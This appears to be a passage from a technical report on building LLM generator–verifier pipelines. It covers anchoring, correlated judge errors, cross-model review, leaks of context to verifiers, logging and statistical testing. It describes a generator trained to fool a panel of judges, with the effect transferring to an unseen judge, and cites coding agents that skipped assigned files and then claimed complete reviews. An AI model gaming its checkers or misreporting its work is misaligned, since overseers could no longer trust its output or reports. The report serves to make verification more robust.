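*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) tested how the order of evidence affected the verdicts of 252 people involved in death investigations. Every participant saw the same autopsy photographs from four deaths, each caused by a single gunshot. They also received a case history and scene photographs that pointed either to suicide or to homicide. Half of the groups saw this context first, and half saw the autopsy photographs first. Participants gave a verdict after each stage and could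 not change the first one later.

The verdicts shifted by 45.4% when the context came second, but by only 16.3% when the autopsy photographs came second. These rates compare the totals for each verdict before and after the second piece of information, so they don't count individual changes that cancel out. The published counts also show how often the final verdict agreed with the context.

| Context pointed to | Context first, autopsy second | Autopsy first, context second |
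|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 59 of 132 (45%) | 94 of 138 (68%) |
| Homicide | 82 of 140 (59%) | 99 of 124 (80%) |

Participants who had already recorded a verdict from the autopsy photographs followed the context more often. Recording a verdict first revealed how strong the context's influence was but did not reduce it.

Nearly half of the experiment's possible final verdicts are missing, and the people who stopped answering may have differed between groups. Following the context is not necessarily a mistake, because wounds alone often can't distinguish suicide from homicide. The results therefore show what influenced the verdicts, but they don't show which order made them more accurate.

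In a preregistered experiment reported in *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most without professional experience, used a standard scale to estimate the risk that a fictional offender would reoffend. They then said how closely their own assessment would follow the scale's result. One group never saw information irrelevant to the task, one saw it before using the scale, and one saw it after using the scale but before giving the final assessment.

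The irrelevant details biased the assessments, and showing them later did not help. The data were 6.45 times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it reduced the bias. The scale left little room for judgement, so the delay mainly protected a step that was already fairly safe from bias. The final assessment, where judgement mattered, still came after the irrelevant details.

For a pipeline, these experiments support withholding irrelevant material altogether instead of showing it late. They also suggest that committing to an answer first protects the verdict only if that answer determines it, as it does in blind solving. A verifier that writes an answer, reads the generator's rationale and then gives an overall opinion is in the same position as the death investigators.

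Someone also has to decide which material to delay. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the recording and read the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Some preferred the recording because it was the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. A pipeline designer may be equally unsure which order is better, but can run both on the same drafts and compare error rates.

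### When two checkers miss the same errors

A second checker is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Two people who trained in different places and worked on different problems will often notice different things, but two calls to one model have the same gaps because they use the same weights.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

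P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a miss rate of p = 0.2 and a correlation of ρ = 0.35, the probability that both checkers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.16 = 0.096, or 9.6%. Of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20. An independent second checker would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one catches only about 10.

Adding more checkers may not make up the difference. A correlation of 0.35 could arise if all the checkers miss the same 8% or so of errors and each independently misses 13% of the rest. The table shows how many errors would then get past every checker.

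| Number of checkers | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8.0% |

When checkers share a blind spot, the second checker provides nearly all of the benefit. Three more reduce the missed errors by less than two points, and each adds false alarms. Checkers' misses can also be correlated without a complete blind spot, for example because some errors are harder to notice, and then extra checkers would help somewhat more.

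*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) puts this argument in terms of information. If a model and its checker share blind spots, repeated critiques give at most as much information about whether the draft is right as knowing whether it falls in a blind spot would. A system that treats five approvals as five independent pieces of evidence will therefore be much too confident. The proof assumes that, once the draft and the blind spot are known, the verdict carries no further information about correctness. This assumption is strong because it rules out a checker that catches ordinary slips. The paper predicts that a fresh context will reset the blind spots only partly, but it doesn't measure how much.

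### How far models' errors overlap

Zhou measured the overlap by giving the same wrong answers to three judges. For the mathematics problems, the judges were a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, and the wrong answers came from a generator trained to score well with a Qwen judge. For the programming problems, the generator had no such training, but two of the judges were Qwen models, and one of those had written the programs.

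| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B |
| False-positive rate of each judge | 91%, 57%, 92% | 45%, 26%, 60% |
| All three accept, if independent | 47% | 7% |
| All three accept, measured | 55% | 16% |
| Measured rate divided by independent rate | 1.17 | 2.38 |

On the mathematics problems, the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between pairs of judges. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, while about 497 would be expected if they had been independent.

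The ratio of 1.17 is close to its maximum of about 1.20. The maximum is this low because the three judges together can't accept more answers than the strictest one accepts alone, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 57%. Requiring all three judges to agree therefore let through almost as many wrong answers as using Llama-3.1-8B alone.

The judges were stricter on the programming problems, which left more room for overlap in their errors to show. The panel let through about one wrong program in six, 2.38 times the rate of about one in 14 expected if those errors had been independent. This ratio is not a clean measure of what different families share, because two of the three judges came from one family, and it rests on only about 70 wrong programs in each of three runs.

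Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s, and the judges are otherwise independent, then:

average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

Plausible wrong answers that convince one judge also convince the others, so unanimous mistakes are more common than they would be if the judges erred independently. Majority voting has the same weakness. Any rule under which an extra approval can never turn an acceptance into a rejection will accept a wrong answer that convinces every judge.

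A generator can learn to exploit this. When Zhou rewarded one for convincing all three mathematics judges at once, the judges came to accept 73% of its wrong answers unanimously, up from 41%. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, had no part in the training, but its false-positive rate on these answers rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou's results for blind solving showed that changing what the judge did worked far better than adding judges.

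This evidence does not establish that models share more errors than people do, because some mistakes are hard for anyone to notice and Zhou had no human panel for comparison. The death investigators' verdicts were also correlated when they read the same case history. Shared context can therefore correlate the mistakes of separate people, just as shared weights correlate those of separate calls. A fresh context addresses only the shared context, so separate calls can still make the same mistakes because of their shared weights.

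### From separate calls to a more independent verifier

In the earliest attempts to build the proof-writing system *QED*, separate calls to the same model still approved too many flawed proofs, so its developers designed a more independent verification stage.

The verifier in the finished system sees only the problem and the proof document. One agent first checks the foundations, including whether the proof changes the wording of the problem and whether each cited theorem exists and matches its source. Another then goes through the argument step by step. Users can also have up to three coding agents from different companies write proofs and check one another's.

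In a test with GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the system produced 214 candidate proofs. The verifier accepted 17, and mathematicians agreed with all 17. *QED* calls this a false-positive rate of zero, but in this report's terms it is a precision of 100%, and the false-positive rate is unknown. A verifier that is wrong about one approval in six could also make 17 correct approvals in a row.

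This good result came from using the same model as generator and verifier, an arrangement the developers had earlier found unreliable. The model, the instructions and the division of checks may all have changed since then, so it is unclear which made the difference. The result does show that a pipeline can reach high precision without a second model, at least when the verifier rejects more than nine in ten candidates.

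### Is a different model the remedy?

A verifier with different weights should share fewer of the generator's errors, and Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the verifier and generator came from different model families. But a different model may also be worse at the task.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested both effects with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which they ran in OpenAI's Codex tool and call Codex. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems and reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program, which was graded on hidden tests.

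| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review raised Codex's score by 18 points, but Claude alone scored slightly higher than the pair. It was also faster and cost 23 cents per problem, compared with 44 cents for the pair. The 18-point gain is therefore weaker support for using a different model as the reviewer than it appears. Someone who can use both models would do better to let Claude write the program and skip the review.

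Codex failed on 33 problems and fixed 21 of those programs when it reviewed them, only five fewer than Claude did. Most of these failures therefore can't have come from a blind spot in the model, which complicates the argument about shared weights. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex checks its first attempt less thoroughly, and it did take less than half as long as Claude to write one. Some failures were also trivial. In one, the reviewer only had to remove formatting marks that had prevented the grading program from reading the code.

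Claude left only ten failures, which is a small sample. Its own review and one by a different model, Codex, each fixed three of them, but Codex's broke ten more working programs. One of those programs found medians correctly with a sorted list, until Codex replaced the list with a different data structure and the program failed the tests.

The prompt may have contributed to the damage. It required a complete program every time, so the reviewer never had to decide whether a change was necessary. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide that first. They also suspect that Codex tends to rewrite while Claude makes small repairs, but they didn't count rewrites. One of their examples of a Claude repair is listed in their table as Codex reviewing itself.

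The study covers one pair of models, but Zhang and Shrestha found much the same across 48 pairs. Review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of 96 directions (each model in a pair reviewing the other), while costing 2.6 to 2.8 times as much. The weaker model was the reviewer in eight of those nine, and in seven of the eight the two models scored within seven points of each other. But of the 26 directions in which the reviewer was weaker by less than eight points, review beat the stronger model in seven and did significantly worse in another seven.

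What a second model could add depends on how often it is right when the stronger one is wrong. Zhang and Shrestha call this share of questions the headroom. If one model alone is right on a share d of the questions, and the two models' accuracies differ by g, then:

headroom = (d − g) / 2

Suppose two models get 90 and 84 of 100 questions right, a difference of six, and on 14 questions exactly one of them is right. The weaker model is then right on (14 − 6) / 2 = 4 questions that the stronger one gets wrong. These four questions are the headroom, so a perfect choice between the models' answers would score 94. If exactly one model is right on only six questions, the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails. The headroom is then zero, and no method of combining their answers can beat the stronger model, even if the models come from different companies.

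In Zhang and Shrestha's model pairs, the headroom averaged 7.5 points. Review was less accurate than the stronger model alone, by 3.1 points when the stronger model reviewed and 1.6 points when the weaker one did. Their small program for choosing between the two solo answers scored 4.2 and 2.7 points higher than review. This was only about one point above the stronger model alone, so the program captured little of the headroom. A team considering a second model can first measure the headroom by testing both models on questions with known answers.

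## Checking that the separation holds and whether it helps

The generator's rationale can reach the verifier even when the designer meant to withhold it. If the separation does hold, it still may not improve the verdicts. A pipeline's ordinary output reveals neither problem, so designers need to test for both.

### How the generator's view gets through

The prompt is the easiest part of the verifier's context to control, but an agent that can open files, or a tool that adds text to each request, can bring in material the prompt's author never included.

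| Route | What it can carry | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Notes, discarded drafts and logs in the working directory | Start the verifier in an empty directory and copy in only the files it needs |
| Shared memory | A saved note such as "Chemistry prize: 1910, confirmed" | Turn memory off and don't link the request to an earlier response |
| Code comments | "This handles weekends correctly" | Remove comments before the verifier judges the code |
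| Commit messages | "Fix date bug, all tests pass" | Export the changed files without the repository's history |
| The generator's summary | A task message that describes the work as finished and correct | Build the message from a fixed template and the original request |
| Metadata | An author field, or a file name such as `final_checked` | Rename files and pass on only an approved list of fields |

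Some systems open these routes on purpose. *VeriHarness* gives the verifier a workspace with the full working record of each of the generator's attempts, so that it can trace a claim to its source. The same workspace would leak the generator's context to a verifier that is supposed to be blind to it.

The anchoring experiments make these leaks a plausible risk, but they mostly tested full answers, rationales and labels, not a stray line in a commit log. If comments are removed, something still has to check that they match the code, and a second call can do that.

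Even when every route between the two contexts is closed, the generator and verifier still share the documents that both need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a separate reviewer may receive the same misleading documentation as the author. If the generator edited the documentation, the verifier should get the version from before those edits.

A leak is hard to rule out afterwards. In Song's comparison of reviewers, GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the files that listed the planted errors, but Song accepts that this doesn't rule out access. Song also didn't record the prompts that the Claude reviewers received. The paper's first version labelled one condition as including the original request, although the experiment's code left it out.

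### A leak in HALLMARK

*HALLMARK* tests whether models can recognise invented or inaccurate references. Some entries include a web address, and a verifier could test the link instead of judging the reference, so the developers meant to hide that field. A generator's rationale can leak in the same way, although this field held a shortcut to the answer rather than a generator's opinion.

The developers kept the address in the stored data, so every program that passed an entry to a verifier had to remove the address itself. One script, written to resume interrupted runs, read the stored files directly and left the address in.

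The developers measured the exposure from their prediction records. In the worst-affected row of the main results table, the address had reached the verifier for 7 of 1,119 entries. They estimated that this could change the false-positive rate, which *HALLMARK* measures over valid references, by less than one percentage point. Because only 513 entries were valid, that estimate holds if no more than five of the seven were valid. If all seven were valid and their verdicts changed, the rate would move by 1.4 points. Either change is small compared with the spread between models, from 5% to 70%, but it could reverse the order of two models less than a point apart.

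The developers now remove the address when they build an entry, so later scripts never receive it. A pipeline can similarly build a single package for the verifier, perhaps containing only the task, the sources and the draft, and give the verifier's code no other input.

Other systems build the boundary into their structure. In *Veritas* (2026), an agent writes verifiers for other agents' tasks, and the code that runs this agent never imports the scoring code, so the correct labels can't reach the agent. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a program and another writes its tests. The two agents have separate job payloads and queues and share no conversation, but they work from the same specification, so they can both miss whatever it leaves out.

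### Logging what the verifier received

Asking the verifier what it read is not a reliable check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

The log has to record the request as it leaves for the model, because the template in the pipeline's code may not be the whole of it. Claude Code and Codex, for example, add their own system instructions. An agent's context also grows whenever it opens a file or runs a tool. For each verifier call, the log should contain:

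- every message in full, including system instructions and tool descriptions
- any identifier that links the request to an earlier response or a stored conversation, since the provider adds that text after the request has left
- every file the verifier opened and every result a tool returned
- the model version, the settings and the unedited reply
- a hash of each input, which is a short code that changes if the input changes

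*Veritas* records such a hash for every input, so its developers can trace each task to the exact material behind it.

A program can then search the log for text that shouldn't be there. In the Curie example, if a call answers a check question without source documents, its context should not contain "1910" or "radium metal". A more general search flags any run of eight or so words that also appears in the generator's conversation but not in the material the designer chose to pass on. Neither search will catch a paraphrase, so somebody should also read a few logs in full.

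Planted markers make leaks easier to find. *HALLMARK* includes unique strings in its data to detect whether a model has memorised it, and no model reproduced one. To check for leaks between generator and verifier, a developer can put one random string in the generator's conversation, another in its notes file and a third in a commit message. If a string appears in the verifier's log, it reveals both the leak and its route.

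Metadata can reveal the answer even if it contains none of the generator's words. For example, if a team adds errors to some of its test drafts, those files may all have later timestamps than the clean ones. To check for such shortcuts, *HALLMARK*'s developers trained a simple classifier on eight surface features, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always guessing the more common class. The 4.6-point difference was just under the five-point limit they had set. A team can run the same test on its own drafts' file names, lengths and dates.

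### Gain over the generator and over the stronger model

Once the verifier sees only what it should, the team has to decide what to compare the pipeline with. Zhang and Shrestha use two measures:

Δ_G = accuracy of the final answers − accuracy of the generator alone

Δ_S = accuracy of the final answers − accuracy of the stronger model alone

Most studies report the first. When the stronger model is the reviewer, the two measures differ by the capability gap γ, which is the difference between the two models' solo accuracies:

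Δ_G = γ + Δ_S

In mathematics, Qwen3-8B alone scored 39.6 points higher than the generator, Llama-3.1-8B, so its review could raise the generator's score by 33.2 points and still leave it 6.4 points below Qwen3-8B alone. A team that looked only at the 33.2-point gain would keep a review step that gave worse results than a single call to Qwen3-8B.

Review by the stronger model improved on the generator by an average of 7.6 points. Zhang and Shrestha split this gain by which model could answer each question alone.

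| Questions | Contribution to the gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the reviewer was right alone | +8.4 |
| Only the generator was right alone | −1.8 |
| Both were right alone, or neither was | +0.9 |

The parts add up to 7.5 because of rounding. The 8.4 points come from answers the reviewer could have given without seeing a draft, which Zhang and Shrestha call capability transfer. The 0.9 is a net figure, since review produced a right answer on 2.9% of the questions where both models had been wrong, and a wrong one on 1.9% where both had been right.

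The split depends only on which answers were right, so it can't show how the reviewer reached them. Some of the 8.4 points may come from drafts that the reviewer actually checked and corrected, but calling the reviewer directly would have produced those gains too.

If one model fills both roles, the gap is zero and the two measures are the same. The pipeline still makes two calls, so the evaluation should also compare it with another way of using two calls.

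### Spending the same calls differently

One alternative is Zhang and Shrestha's selector, a small program that chooses between the answers the two models give on their own. They estimate the compute a call uses by multiplying the model's parameter count by the number of tokens it reads and writes.

| Use of the two models | Cost (stronger model alone = 1) | Accuracy against the stronger model alone |
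|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews | 2.8 | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews | 2.6 | −1.6 points |
| Selector | 1.9 | +1.2 points |

Review costs more because the reviewer reads the generator's whole answer and then writes almost as much as it would alone. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one. If written tokens count four times as much, the costs are closer together, at 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9.

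For mathematics and knowledge questions, Zhang and Shrestha trained a separate selector for each pair of models on 1,000 labelled questions (ones with known answers). The simpler rule based on average word probability needed no labels, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. A team already needs some labelled questions to find out which of its models is stronger, so training the selector adds only a modest requirement.

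The selector captured only about 15% of the headroom. JEV, a commercial judging model that read both answers in both orders, gained 4.1 points over the stronger model alone, at a cost of 4 to 21 cents per 1,000 questions. JEV makes extra calls, so the two methods aren't compared at equal calls, but its result suggests that choosing between independent answers can gain much more than the selector did.

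An equal-call comparison is also possible for finished work that has no single answer. Song pooled the findings of pairs of reviews, with each reviewer shown only the work. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the 30 pieces, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.18).

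### Setting up a test of one's own pipeline

A team deciding whether to show its verifier the generator's rationale should collect a fixed set of drafts and label each one right or wrong. The same model should then judge every draft with and without the rationale, using the same number of calls each time.

When comparing a verifier with and without the generator's context, the rest of the prompt should stay identical, because wording alone can change the results. *HALLMARK* tried four wordings of its prompt on 150 references, and the share of valid references that a model flagged varied by 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model.

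Both conditions should also run in the same period, because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of *HALLMARK*'s valid references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. A team that removed the rationale between those dates might have attributed the increase to its new prompt.

Failed calls can also affect the result. Song had three models review the 30 pieces with and without the original request. Leaving out the request raised the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model, by 3.0 points when Song excluded sessions that crashed or returned unreadable output. The gain fell to 0.9 points when those sessions were counted as reviews with no findings. Most of the failures had occurred in Flash's sessions without the request. A team should decide how to count failures before it sees the results.

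Repeated runs are necessary even when the model version is fixed and the model is set to choose its most likely words. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judge models identical inputs ten times under those settings. Verdicts flipped between runs at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Longer reviews can vary more. In Song's, the number of errors found fell by half between the first run and the third.

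The wrong drafts should include the generator's own errors as well as planted ones. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the false references that the developers made by altering real ones, but only 65.6% of those that a language model wrote. Planted errors can therefore make a verifier look better than it is, but they are still useful because the team knows exactly where they are.

Natural errors aren't always harder to catch. GPT-5.1 caught 89.1% of 46 false references taken from real incidents. One likely reason is that 79% of such references had several faults, compared with 13% of altered references. The best natural errors for a test come from the generator the team uses.

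A quick trial before the full test can expose a useless verifier. *Veritas* gives each new verifier a candidate known to be wrong, such as the state of a task before any work has begun. If the verifier accepts it, the system generates another verifier.

### A worked example with McNemar's test

Suppose the team has 200 wrong drafts and 200 right ones. The verifier judges each draft five times with the rationale and five times without it, and the majority verdict counts. These are invented results for the wrong drafts:

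| | Accepts without the rationale | Rejects without the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts with the rationale | 70 | 24 |
| Rejects with the rationale | 10 | 96 |

Hiding the rationale lowers the false-positive rate from 47% (94 of 200) to 40% (80 of 200). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It excludes the 166 drafts that got the same verdict both times, because they give no information about the effect of the rationale. Of the other 34, the verdict improved on 24 and got worse on 10. If the rationale made no difference, each of these verdicts would have been equally likely to improve or get worse.

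With b and c as the two counts of disagreements, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the formula:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 10)² / 34 ≈ 5.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact version of the test, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses, calculates the coin-toss probability directly and is safer when there are few disagreements. Here it gives p = 0.024. A test that treated the two conditions as separate samples of drafts would give p = 0.16 and miss the effect, because it ignores that the same drafts appear in both.

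The correct drafts need the same test. Suppose hiding the rationale makes the verifier reject 18 correct drafts it had accepted and accept 12 it had rejected, so the true-positive rate falls from 84% to 81%. McNemar's test gives p = 0.36, but that doesn't rule out harm from hiding the rationale.

Discrimination rises from 37 points to 41. The 95% interval for this gain, calculated from both sets of disagreements, runs from about −4 to +12. The team has evidence that the verifier accepts fewer wrong drafts without the rationale, but not that it is better at telling right drafts from wrong ones. It may only have become stricter. If a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless rejection, the added strictness could be reason enough to hide the rationale. Otherwise the team needs more data. With four times as many drafts and the same rates, the interval would only just exclude zero.

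Small tests are rarely conclusive. Five disagreements that all go the same way give p = 0.06, so the exact test needs at least six to reach the 5% level. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compared human and model judges on small sets of audio clips, shows this limit. Only 2 of its 48 comparisons were significant, and in both, all eight clips favoured the same judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that a test on 400 items needs roughly 40 to 50 disagreements. The result also depends on how the disagreements split. If the 34 disagreements in the example had divided 20 to 14, the exact test would have given p = 0.39.

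The sample size is 200 drafts, even though running the verifier five times on each produces 1,000 verdicts. Treating those verdicts as independent would make chance differences look significant. Using the majority verdict for each draft avoids this, but it hides some of the noise that would affect a pipeline with a single verifier call, so the team should also report the average error rates of single runs. Comparing two sets of five runs from the same condition would show how many disagreements arise by chance.

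Testing many items also raises the risk of a false positive. If a team tests eight context items separately and none has any effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level can be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). The team can correct for the number of tests or check any apparent effect on new drafts. If a program can check the drafts' answers, the team can also use the same labelled set for the solve-accuracy probe and the anchoring test.
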